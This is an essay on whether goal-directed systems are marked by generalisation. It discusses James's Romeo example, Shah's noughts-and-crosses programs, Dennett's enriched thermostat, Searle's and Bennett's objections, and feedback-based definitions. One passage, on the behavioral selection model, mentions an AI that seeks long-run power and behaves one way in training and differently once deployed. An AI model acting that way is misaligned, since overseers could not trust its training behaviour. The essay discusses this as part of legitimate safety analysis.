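# Goal-directedness as generalisation: how a system behaves when its environment changes, and what that requires of it

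## What it means to say that a goal-directed system generalises

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour centres on bringing about some outcome. People are the clearest example, while frogs, heating controls and chess programs are more doubtful. Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have looked for a criterion that distinguishes goal-directed systems from things that merely happen to produce a result. One candidate is generalisation. On this view, a system has a goal if its behaviour keeps serving that goal after its environment changes.

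William James (1918) explained the idea in *The Principles of Psychology*, which he finished in 1890, by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card and never move round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall is built between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to reach it, while the filings follow a fixed path whether or not it leads to the magnet. James made the same contrast using air bubbles and a frog under water. Bubbles rising into an upturned jar stay trapped beneath its bottom, although a small detour would free them, whereas a frog in the same position explores until it finds its way down and out round the rim.

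James took this pattern as the criterion of mind, but most later writers have drawn weaker conclusions from it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) asked what people mean when they warn that a capable AI system will pursue the wrong goal, and his answer does not depend on the system having a mind. He calls a system goal-directed if there is some goal such that an observer can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He imagines two programs that play noughts and crosses. One computes each move from the rules, searching through the possible continuations on the assumption that the opponent also plays well (the minimax method). The other looks up every position in a table of moves. They play identically, so no amount of watching the ordinary game would distinguish them. Shah then reverses the rule, so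 that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, while the program that uses the table loses to almost anybody.

The definition depends heavily on what counts as "some goal". Shah thinks human well-being should count and "follow this particular policy" should not, but he admits he has no theory of the difference, and without one any behaviour fits some goal. The definition also depends on an observer. Shah allows that a goal may be our best model of a system only because we know so little about the system, in which case the model need not be accurate. Generalisation is a fact about the system as well as about the observer only if predictions based on the goal prove correct across many new situations.

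Researchers still use definitions of this kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) treats an AI's "motivation" to bring about X as a pattern that favours whichever actions the AI expects to lead to X. It models only inputs and outputs, and doesn't claim that the AI contains anything structured like a motivation. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model is useful because an AI that seeks long-run power and one that seeks a high score on the current task may behave identically in training but very differently once deployed.

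In their 2021 review of the literature on goal-directedness, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman turned the idea into a test for proposed definitions. Under an acceptable definition, generalisation should increase with goal-directedness, for some suitable sense of generalisation that captures how behaviour adapts to changes in the environment. The reviewers looked for a rebuttal of the claim that goal-directedness entails generalisation, at least given some competence, and found none. Their other four tests require a definition to restrict what can count as a goal, to make goals useful for explaining and predicting behaviour, to connect goal-directedness with attention to long-term consequences, and to connect it with efficiency. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* adopts these four as a summary of the behavioural view.

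That is weaker support than it may sound, because the three authors were collecting intuitions from the literature without vouching for them, and agreement among writers shows only how they use a word. A later paper, Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), comes closer to challenging the claim. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, since a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system, though it does not deny that goal-directed systems generalise. Suppose a mouse runs towards cheese in a maze. Would it run towards cheese in a different maze, or towards cream cheese, or towards cheese that it could eat only tomorrow? Each answer narrows down the goal, and the observer decides how detailed a description to use. This matters for generalisation because "the same goal in a changed environment" has no definite meaning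 until someone has settled what the goal was.

### Kinds of change and kinds of response

The reviewers' phrase "suitable sense" also leaves several distinctions unstated, which a robot vacuum cleaner can illustrate. Suppose the robot has a map of the flat, senses walls and dirt, and has the goal of a clean floor.

A cleaning robot has a new starting point if its owner sets it down in the bedroom instead of the hall and changes nothing else about the flat or the job. It has a new environment if the things that matter are in different places or its actions have different effects. For example, the owner may move the sofa, or lay a thick rug on which the wheels slip, so that the same motor command carries the robot only half as far. It has a new goal if the owner tells it to clean only the kitchen.

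Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take, expresses the same divisions mathematically. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a "context" *z* controls where the system starts, what each action leads to and what earns reward. If *s* is the state of the world and *a* is an action, then a new starting point is a change in the distribution ρ₀(*s* | *z*), a new environment is a change in the probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *z*) of reaching the next state *s′*, and a new goal is a change in the reward R(*s*, *a* | *z*). Another survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), adds a change in observation alone, such as a smear on the cleaner's camera that makes an unchanged flat look different.

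The claim that generalisation marks a goal is mainly about new environments. A new starting point is an easier test, which many simple devices pass. Taking on a new goal is a separate ability, which a goal-directed system could lack entirely. James's frog wants air, and nobody can give it a different goal. Whether a change counts as a new environment or a new goal, however, depends on how the goal is described. Shah's reversed rule is a new environment for a player whose goal is to win, but a new goal for a player whose goal was to get three in a row.

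After the owner lays the rug, the cleaner may change its internal state at once. Its sensors detect the wheels slipping, and it adds the rug to its map and turns its wheels for longer. It may instead relearn, performing badly for two weeks until its settings have shifted to ones that work. Or it may not adapt at all, and the manufacturer, after enough complaints, redesigns it from outside with new software. Someone who first sees the cleaner a month later would see it cross the rug in all three cases.

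Whether a system generalises can depend on where one draws its boundary. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A human usually qualifies, since one can simply tell a human what has changed. A mouse can qualify by learning over repeated trials. A program that has finished training and can no longer learn generally does not qualify, but the program together with its training process does, because training in a different world would have produced a different program. A thermostat together with its designers also qualifies. Kenton and colleagues take from this the insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. One can accept that and still ask whose goal it is. If a cleaning robot copes with a new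 rug only because its manufacturer's engineers modify it, that is good evidence that the engineers want clean floors, but rather poor evidence about the robot's own goals.

Relearning also takes far more experience than changing behaviour immediately. Reinforcement learning tends to fit a system to the peculiarities of its training environment, and according to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), unlearning them can take millions of further interactions, if it is possible at all. "Zero-shot" tests therefore allow no practice in the new setting. A system that fails such a test may still pass one that allows practice, so a report that it "did not generalise" is hard to interpret without knowing how long it had to adapt.

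### Policy, regret, world model and competence

A policy is the rule by which a system's observations, memory and, where someone supplies one, goal determine its actions. In the simplest case it depends only on the present state, and Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The rule may be a table or a long calculation. The definition helps to keep the three responses apart. When the rug goes onto the cleaner's map, the memory changes and the policy does not, since the same rule now has different contents to work on. Relearning alters the rule itself, and redesign replaces it. (How much to count as memory and how much as policy is partly a matter of bookkeeping, so the border between the first two cases is not sharp.)

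Regret is the amount by which a policy does worse than the best possible policy in the same environment. If V stands for the score that a policy can expect there, then

regret = V(best policy) − V(π).

Suppose the machine loses a point for every minute it spends cleaning. The best possible route takes 40 minutes and the machine takes 50, so its regret is 10. After the sofa moves, the best route takes 55 minutes and the machine takes 65. The machine is slower, but its regret is still 10. Regret is the fairer measure of whether the machine has coped with the change, because raw performance also counts the 15 minutes that moving the sofa added to the best route.

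A world model is information in the system from which one could predict the effects of its actions on the environment. The cleaner's world model would include its map and some record of how far its wheels carry it on each kind of floor. Behaviour in familiar surroundings does not fully reveal a system's world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that even if an AI system is competent and acts optimally given its own world model, its past behaviour only partly determines its actions in new environments, because different world models may make different actions optimal. Suppose two cleaners both aim at a clean floor and behave identically on bare boards, but one has a model that treats rugs as solid obstacles. At the first rug, that cleaner stops at the edge while the other carries on, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the one that stopped had lost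 its goal.

Competence is how well a system achieves a goal, as distinct from whether it has that goal. A cleaner with a worn brush may seek out every dirty patch in the flat and still leave most of the dirt behind. One of Arghal and colleagues' main criticisms of purely behavioural tests is that a system may fail consistently because its ability is limited, and such tests cannot distinguish this from the absence of a goal. In their own experiments, a language model has to find its way across grids of squares. As one precaution, they change a grid without making it harder by reflecting it, rotating it, or swapping the start with the destination, which keeps the shortest route the same length. If the model did worse on the changed grid, a harder route could not be the reason.

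### Definitions by behaviour and definitions by structure

James and Shah both define goal-directedness by what a system does. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, prefers a structural definition, based on what is inside the system, which he calls "cognitive". This is partly because a system can try to achieve a goal without taking the best actions for it, and a definition based only on inputs and outputs handles such cases badly. He lists six traits, all matters of degree: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by the value of their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Flexibility, the trait that corresponds to generalisation, is the ability to adapt plans as circumstances change. An inflexible system continues the same pattern of behaviour, much as animals do when they act from habit.

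Ngo also considers how inflexible systems might arise. One could develop in an environment where a single initial plan is usually enough, or where planning takes too much time away from acting. Another could belong to a group that plans jointly, and be able to carry out its part of the plan but not revise it. Both kinds of system may show no defect until something changes.

Ngo's criterion is about adapting plans, so a system must have plans to meet it. A system can therefore satisfy Shah's criterion without satisfying Ngo's, or the reverse. A table large enough to list a good move for every position under every variant of the rules would pass Shah's test on all those variants but have no plans. A system that revised its plans at every turn but always misjudged its own strength would have Ngo's flexibility, yet might look aimless from outside. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*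 compares the two sorts of definition to two senses of honesty, tending to tell the truth and valuing it. The paper's structural counterpart to generalisation is an optimisation process somewhere in the system that can achieve the system's goal in a broad range of environments.

Nobody has yet made either sort of definition exact enough to settle the matter by calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work to be done. We therefore need evidence from several sources, and we have three questions to ask about it.

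Under the reviewers' proviso about competence, a system can have a goal and still fail to serve it in a changed environment. With that proviso, the claim that goal-directedness requires generalisation is defensible only if competence can be measured separately. Otherwise every failure can count as incompetence, and no evidence could refute the claim.

An awkward case in James's own chapter raises the question of whether this is sufficient. If a physiologist puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If the physiologist then amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes inferred that the movement had a purpose. James reported their reasoning without endorsing it, and a few pages later he likened the movements of such frogs to those of a jumping-jack. The frog's body has changed rather than its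 surroundings, but like Romeo it reaches the same end by other means, and it does so without a brain to have that end in view.

It is not yet known what a system must contain to generalise. A maze-solving program may search systematically or rely on a good set of rules of thumb, and in many mazes the two behave alike. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that a system which behaves as if it had a goal will also contain an explicit goal and a process that optimises for it. Enough rules of thumb might instead be sufficient, but it would then be unclear how many changes of environment they could handle.

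## The thought experiment: Dennett's thermostat

A household thermostat has so few parts that anyone can learn what they all do, which makes it a good example for asking what a system must contain in order to generalise. In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) imagined adding to a thermostat until it began to resemble a person. He wanted to know what makes it true that something has beliefs, and what makes a belief about a particular boiler rather than something else. The part of his answer that bears on generalisation is his account of how a device and its environment come to constrain each other.

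### Three stances and a lectern

Dennett begins with ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anybody can tell from the front of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. That prediction is good only while the clock works as designed, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

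Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs, and then which desires, the agent ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett starts by assuming that the system believes all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from somebody the believer had good reason to trust. People use this strategy on each other constantly. Dennett thinks it also works, at least a little, on clams, chess programs, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

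Shah's later criterion for goal-directedness is much the same as Dennett's strategy, on which other researchers have since built formal measures. The strategy also faces the difficulty that Shah left open, that any behaviour fits some goal. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett rejects the description because it gives no predictive power that people lacked before. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and whoever proposed the belief and desire chose them to fit.

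The fault is plainer if the porters move the lectern. An agent that wanted to stay at the centre would try to get back, but the lectern stays where they leave it. Adding that the lectern now takes its new position for the centre would save the description, but a description changed to fit the behaviour afterwards never predicts it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, excludes such cases in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He prefers the ascription that explains a thing's behaviour with the fewest beliefs, so a stone that never changes or does anything gets none.

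But predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat gains nothing by ascribing beliefs to it. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked Dennett whether people would likewise have no beliefs from the point of view of Martians who could predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the motions of particles. Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But countless other movements, by him or by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what all these movements have in common.

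Dennett then imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after a Mrs Gardner takes a telephone call. She learns that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every turn on the route, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles from the house. The Earthling can ignore these details because the driver will respond to whatever the traffic does. Dennett describes such patterns as absorbing physical perturbations, the same feature that James saw in Romeo but not in the iron filings.

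Observers may choose whether to take the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that whether it succeeds is an objective matter. He would not accept Rajcic and Søgaard's later conclusion that goal-directedness depends on the observer. He does allow that two different interpretations of the same person may predict about equally well, and that in some such cases no further fact settles which is right.

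### Beliefs about nothing in particular

Dennett at first allows the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. The beliefs include whether the room is too cold or too hot, whether the boiler is running, and how to make the room warmer. McCarthy is stricter with his own example, a thermostat that acts only when the temperature is a degree above or below its setting. He ascribes three beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

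Even a handful of beliefs is too generous, Dennett decides, since a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. He therefore replaces the words with letters. The device can believe that the A is too F, or that it is too G, and that doing K is the way to make the A more F. An engineer could connect the same control unit to different sensors and switches, and the letters would then stand for different things:

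| | Heating a room | Filling a tank | Driving a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the room | the tank | the train |
| F | warm | full | fast |
| G | cold | empty | slow |
| K | turn on the boiler | open the inlet | open the throttle |

The unit works the same way internally in all three columns. Its state is about a particular boiler only because wires connect the unit to that boiler.

Dennett then enriches the connections. He gives the thermostat an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He adds enough geography for it to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also has it choose the boiler fuel, buy the fuel from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and check the weather stripping. These abilities require far more complicated internal machinery, particularly if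 the eye is general-purpose and doesn't only detect shivering.

Each addition leaves fewer things that the internal states could be about, because it adds a relation that the environment must satisfy. The bare unit needs only a quantity that rises and falls and some means of pushing it up. The eye also requires something visible that regularly accompanies a low reading, as shivering accompanies cold. This rules out the speed of a train, for example, because slowness does not make passengers huddle together. The geography requires the quantity to vary with place and month as temperature does, and the fuel-buying requires something on sale that pushes it up. In logical terms, Dennett treats the device's states as sentences with uninterpreted words, and the more sentences there are, the fewer interpretations make them all true.

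This depends on the device's internal connections as well as its sensors, because an eye whose signals reached no other part of the device would exclude nothing. Dennett therefore stresses that enrichment lets the device derive each belief-like state from more of its other states and use it as a premise in more of its reasoning.

### Two illustrations: attachments and ciphers

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 different attachments would suit the bare control unit, and that every added sensor or effector (a part that acts on the world, such as a switch) rules out nine in ten of those still remaining. The eye leaves 100 attachments, the ear leaves 10 and the fuel-buying leaves 1. In general,

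attachments remaining after *k* additions = 1,000 × (1/10)ᵏ.

Starting with a million attachments, six additions would be enough instead of three. The reduction is this steep only if each addition tests something new. A second thermometer beside the first would rule out almost nothing, and no sensor can rule out an attachment that matches the real one in every respect the device can detect.

Dennett cites McCarthy's analogy between ascribing beliefs to a machine and solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses at the cipher until the cryptogram turns into a plausible message. She doesn't prove that her solution is the only one, but people almost never find two different solutions unless the cryptogram is very short.

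One can work out how short for a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter of the alphabet stands for some other letter throughout. The key is one of 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements of the alphabet, so identifying it takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 88 yes-or-no questions. If all letters were equally likely, each letter of the message could carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5. The remaining 3.2 bits are redundancy, and the codebreaker relies on them, because a wrong key usually turns the cryptogram into something that breaks the regularities of English. Hence

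letters needed ≈ 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28.

After 20 letters, about 2²⁴ keys, or 17 million, still produce acceptable English. After 28, fewer than one wrong key is expected to do so. Each additional letter leaves about one in nine of the remaining wrong keys, close to the invented rate for sensors. Even when the reading is certain, part of the key may remain unknown, because a message can't reveal the substitute for a letter it never uses.

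A simple thermostat is like a cryptogram of three different letters, which could just as well read "cat" as "dog". A person is more like an encrypted library, which has practically only one sensible reading. The comparison has two weaknesses. We can measure the redundancy of English by counting letters in books, but nobody has a similar figure for thermostats or people, so the analogy shows how an interpretation could become practically unique but not how soon it does. The codebreaker also assumes that the message is in English, while an interpreter of devices has to assume that the device works, meaning that its beliefs are mostly true and its actions mostly sensible.

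### The two-way constraint

According to Dennett, enriching the thermostat makes the device and its environment constrain each other. In one direction, a fixed state limits the environments that the device suits. If someone freezes the enriched thermostat when it has registered Winnipeg, December, two people shivering on the sofa and an almost empty oil tank, it will behave sensibly only where all of this is true, and nobody could use it to control a train. The bare thermostat, frozen in its one state of "too G", would suit any cold room, empty tank or slow train.

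The environment also constrains the device's state. If the enriched thermostat's state is free to change and somebody moves it to a different environment, its senses are discriminating enough to detect the difference and drive it into a new state in which, Dennett says, it will operate effectively. In Phoenix in July, for example, it would stop expecting cold and stop ordering oil.

The same connections make any one state of the device fit fewer environments and let the device adjust to more environments by changing its state. For example, if its state depends on whether people are shivering, that state can be wrong about them, and the device can also correct it when they stop.

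While its goal stays the same, the bare control unit can adjust only a little. If someone opens a window, for instance, it keeps the boiler on for longer. It may seem the more adaptable of the two because it can be moved from a room to a tank without any change inside, but an engineer has to refit it, and the unit does not detect the change and serves a different goal afterwards.

Dennett uses the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment to show that enriching a system never quite ties it to a single possible environment. Twin Earth is a replica of Earth, down to the scuff marks on a neighbour's shoes, except for some property that people cannot detect. What its inhabitants call water, for instance, has a different chemical composition. A person who instantly changed places with her replica would never notice, just as the control unit cannot tell a room from a tank. But while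 a thermostat could be in the same state in radically different worlds, a person's Twin Earth must be almost identical to Earth, or her state will change dramatically when she arrives. Her belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in her own cellar because that is the one she is actually connected to, and the same is true of the thermostat's belief.

Dennett infers that there is "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world. The simplest thermostat has a minimally demanding representation, and fancier thermostats, household robots and people have increasingly demanding ones. An observer first discovers that the intentional strategy works, and then tries to interpret some internal states as representations because of the part they play in regulating behaviour. Nobody could recognise these representations just by opening the device up.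 Simple and complex systems still differ, even without a sharp step between them, and Dennett adds that understanding how a simple system is organised helps very little in understanding a complex one.

### From beliefs to goals

The argument so far concerns what beliefs are about, but two of its phrases bear on goals. Dennett writes that a device in a fixed state needs a specific environment in order "to operate properly", and that after a change it will "operate effectively". Both phrases assume a standard of success, which the connections between device and world do not provide. In the intentional stance, the predictor provides it by asking what the system ought to desire.

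Without such a standard, a device could meet both halves of the constraint and have no goal. Each state of a weather station that measures wind, rain, pressure and humidity fits only very specific weather, and the station changes state when the weather changes, but it never acts to change the weather. A faulty thermostat whose setting drifts towards the current room temperature will also settle into a state that suits its surroundings, but only because its target has moved. A goal-directed system therefore needs something that influences which actions it takes and stays the same while its record of the environment changes, as the setting does in an ordinary thermostat.

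A fault in McCarthy's own heating suggests that a system with rich senses needs more than a fixed goal. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water temperature. Neither thermostat was at fault. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water but could not, because a valve had stuck, and the system could not register that its action had failed. The household coped by turning off the whole system until the house cooled down, then letting both parts warm up together. McCarthy remarks that the heating system was physically capable of doing the same, even if it lacked the knowledge or the will.

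A flow meter on the pipe would have let the system detect the failure. To remedy it, the system would also have needed a rule from a designer who had foreseen stuck valves, a model of the pipes from which to work out what to do, or a way to try different actions and keep those that cooled the upstairs rooms. A fish on a river bank has a worse version of the same problem. It senses the change and its state alters dramatically, as a person's would on a badly matched Twin Earth, but it does not operate effectively.

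Besides its senses, Dennett's enriched thermostat has some knowledge of geography and can reason from it, so its success in Phoenix is plausible. But suppose an electrician has reversed the wiring, so that K now cools the room. More eyes and ears would only provide more evidence of cold, and the thermostat would respond by cooling the room further, unless it could learn from the results that K's effect had changed. Such learning also requires the thermostat to retain its goal, because a colder room is a bad result only for a system that is still trying to keep the room warm. Dennett's claim that a changed environment pushes the device into an effective new state therefore holds where the device's existing knowledge covers the change, or where it can learn. Richer perception alone supports only the weaker claim that the state will change.

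### Searle's complaint

John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, objected to the whole approach because it attributes beliefs to thermostats. He quoted McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and answered that the study of the mind starts from such facts as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so any theory that denies this is therefore false. He argued that if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then so do telephones and adding machines, and the theory can no longer explain how a mind differs from a liver. He thought people talk of thermostats perceiving things because tools are extensions of their users' purposes.

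McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never ascribed beliefs to machinery in general, and that doing so is useful only where beliefs are the best way of expressing what somebody knows about a system. Suppose an adult tells a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace. The child can predict the outcome from what she already understands about being fooled. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set of one, but the system includes those numbers. McCarthy (1983) wrote that leaving out the easy cases would be like starting the number system at two.

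This is a good defence of a way of talking, but it does not show that a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do, which is what Searle denied.

Searle has another argument that applies to the enrichment itself. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to one another. The man's written answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Some of Searle's critics replied that a computer inside a robot, with a camera and working limbs, would genuinely understand. Searle responds by putting the man inside the robot. The man doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out drive the motors. He still doesn't understand the symbols, and Searle concludes that the robot has no beliefs or desires either. If Searle is right, giving the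 thermostat an eye and an ear doesn't bring it any closer to having beliefs about heat.

Dennett's view rules out this conclusion, because he holds that only a role in regulating behaviour could make an internal feature a representation. Searle's robot has internal states with that role, but Searle says that something is still missing. Neither argument gives the other side a reason to change its view, since each assumes what the other denies. The dispute matters less for goal-directedness than for belief. Searle agrees that it would be rational to ascribe mental states to a robot that behaved like a human over a wide range of situations, until one found out how it worked. He gives no reason to doubt that such a robot would behave as the stance predicts, or that it would find another route when someone blocked its path. His argument challenges the inference from this behaviour to a mind that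 wants to reach its destination, and a behavioural definition of goal-directedness like Shah's does not depend on that inference.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett sided with Dennett but wanted to exclude the thermostat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition", under which an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is legitimate only when it unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose that whenever a sea creature picks up a trace of some chemical, it waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth. A single link between stimulus and movement covers all the facts, so ascribing a desire for food adds nothing. Another animal runs, swims, climbs or kills in response to various smells and sounds. Its movements have no physical feature in common, and neither do the stimuli. The episodes are united by the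 fact that in each one the animal could do something to get food, and did. An observer who sees this can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", which no account of a single mechanism would allow.

Bennett refines the condition to allow for mistakes. The animal need only be in a situation that seems to its senses like ones where food is available, and make a movement that would probably have brought it food in those situations. An animal that snaps at a windblown piece of bark can then count as trying to catch a fly, especially if it passes up other chances to eat bark. Bennett grants that the thermostat fits the basic form of a goal explanation, since it does whatever it "thinks" will bring about the temperature it "wants". But one mechanism accounts for everything it does. He accepts that unity comes in degrees but maintains that some things have too little of it to qualify.

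The condition captures much of what makes generalisation look like evidence of a goal. But it also raises the problem of what justifies expecting an animal that has so far run, swum and climbed for its food to dig for it now, since the pattern might be a coincidence. Bennett offers two grounds for the prediction. Evolution may have given the animal many separate mechanisms and preserved them because they all led to food. Or the animal may have food as a goal and be able to learn which movements get it in which circumstances.

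Evolution and learning each give only limited grounds for expecting an animal to succeed in new circumstances. An evolved animal could in theory have completely rigid links between stimulus and movement, which would feed it only in a certain kind of world, though Bennett bets that no such animal exists. He also notes that an animal that relies on learning must already have met the relevant clues and tried the movements, even if the observer has not seen it do so, so digging may be new to the observer but not to the animal. Success at the first attempt, in circumstances that neither the animal nor its ancestors have met, would need a further explanation, such as an ability to work out the effects of untried actions.

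Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, answered that a concept one theorist finds unifying may seem to another like inflated shorthand for a list of reflexes. No system responds appropriately to every new circumstance, and systems only approximate that ideal to varying degrees, as real bearings approximate a frictionless one. Even among engineers, some have brilliant insights while others are so bound by habit that they adopt whichever solution occurs to them. Dennett sees only differences of degree in flexibility, with no point at which a system becomes the real thing. He agrees with Bennett that evolution or learning can justify predicting new responses, and he thinks his own constraints on the intentional stance already include Bennett's considerations about the food-seeking animal.

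Dennett is right that the unity condition sets no exact threshold, and Bennett hardly claims that it does. An observer can still use the condition to check whether one link between stimulus and response would explain everything seen so far. One such link explains everything the bare thermostat does, so it fails the condition. The enriched thermostat meets it, because it may respond to a thermometer reading, a shiver or a complaint by lighting the boiler, ordering oil or dealing with a draught. Dennett and Bennett differ mainly over whether to call the bare thermostat a very poor example of a goal-directed system or no example at all.

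### What the thought experiment can establish

A thought experiment can show that something is possible, or that one claim does not follow from another. The rewired control unit, which an engineer could easily build, shows convincingly that identical machinery can serve different ends, so examining the machinery alone does not always reveal the goal. This is a difficulty for definitions of goal-directedness by internal structure, at least for simple systems, because the structure may identify a goal only together with its connections to the world. Enriching the thermostat shows how that ambiguity could shrink, but not how fast it shrinks in any real system, or whether real systems with rich senses do adjust. Those questions need experiment or, under exact assumptions, proof. Later theorems about regulators and agents support some parts of the claim and limit others.

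Dennett considers it confirmed beyond doubt that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. He treats what philosophers call the language of thought as a separate empirical hypothesis. It holds that a matching pattern in the brain produces the behaviour, with internal states that divide into parts roughly as sentences divide into words. He takes it seriously because when designers give a system ten per cent more inputs, or ten per cent more freedom of movement, its internal complexity tends to increase by orders of magnitude. For example, a table of responses needs an entry for every combination of inputs. If there are 100 inputs that are each either on or off, adding ten more multiplies the number of entries by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

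Dennett thinks that the brain must use an economical and extensible scheme of representation, because it is finite, compact and fast, yet keeps learning new behaviour almost without limit. Human language is the only model we have of such a scheme. He sums up the argument as "what else could it be?" and treats it as a reason to investigate the hypothesis that the brain uses something like a language, not as a proof. He notes that every version of the hypothesis proposed by then ran into the same explosion of complexity. The argument counts against a complete table of responses like the one in Shah's noughts-and-crosses program, because such a table would soon become too large to store. It counts much less against a modest collection of rules of thumb, since one rule can cover many combinations of inputs.

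## Definitions of goal-directed behaviour and their counterexamples

Neither Dennett nor Bennett offered a definition of goal-directedness that would classify every case. Engineers, biologists and philosophers had been trying to write one since the 1940s, when self-steering torpedoes made it harder to claim that only living things have purposes. Most of them wanted a definition that referred only to ordinary causes and effects. Defining a machine's purpose by its designer's intentions would only explain one purpose in terms of another, and a machine may pursue something its designer never intended.

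### Control by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call an object's behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. The object must also supply its own energy, which rules out a thrown stone. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock's behaviour is not purposeful in this sense because its orderly movement has no final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful.

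Since "may interpret" is vague, they looked for a mechanism and settled on negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal (the error) controls what the machine does next. Suppose that a torpedo points 8 degrees away from its target and that each correction removes a fraction *k* of the error. Then

next error = (1 − *k*) × present error.

If *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. If *k* is 2.5, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the error goes from 8 degrees to −12, 18 and −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a light in widening swings like these. They compare it to a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand swings further and further as a glass nears the mouth, until the water spills.

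The patient who tries to drink and fails still fits the definition, because the error still controls the movement, however badly. Movements too fast for feedback are harder to fit. When a snake strikes at a frog, it receives no signals from the frog once the strike has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. These claims are consistent only if the signals from the goal can arrive before the movement starts, and then "feedback" means little more than looking at the goal before moving.

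The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that feedback makes goal-directed processes more precise but is not what makes them goal-directed. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that, for Mayr, a process is goal-directed because an evolved program, chiefly genetic, guides it and specifies its end. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that a knee jerk follows such a program without having a goal. He also objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must use something else to judge whether a process is goal-directed. Okasha finds this second objection weak, because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed.

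### Plasticity, persistence and matched responses

Other definitions start from how many ways a system can reach the same result. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) sets out two conditions that most of them share. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise push it off course. A falcon is plastic because it can reach its prey from anywhere in a field, and persistent because it alters its flight when the prey runs.

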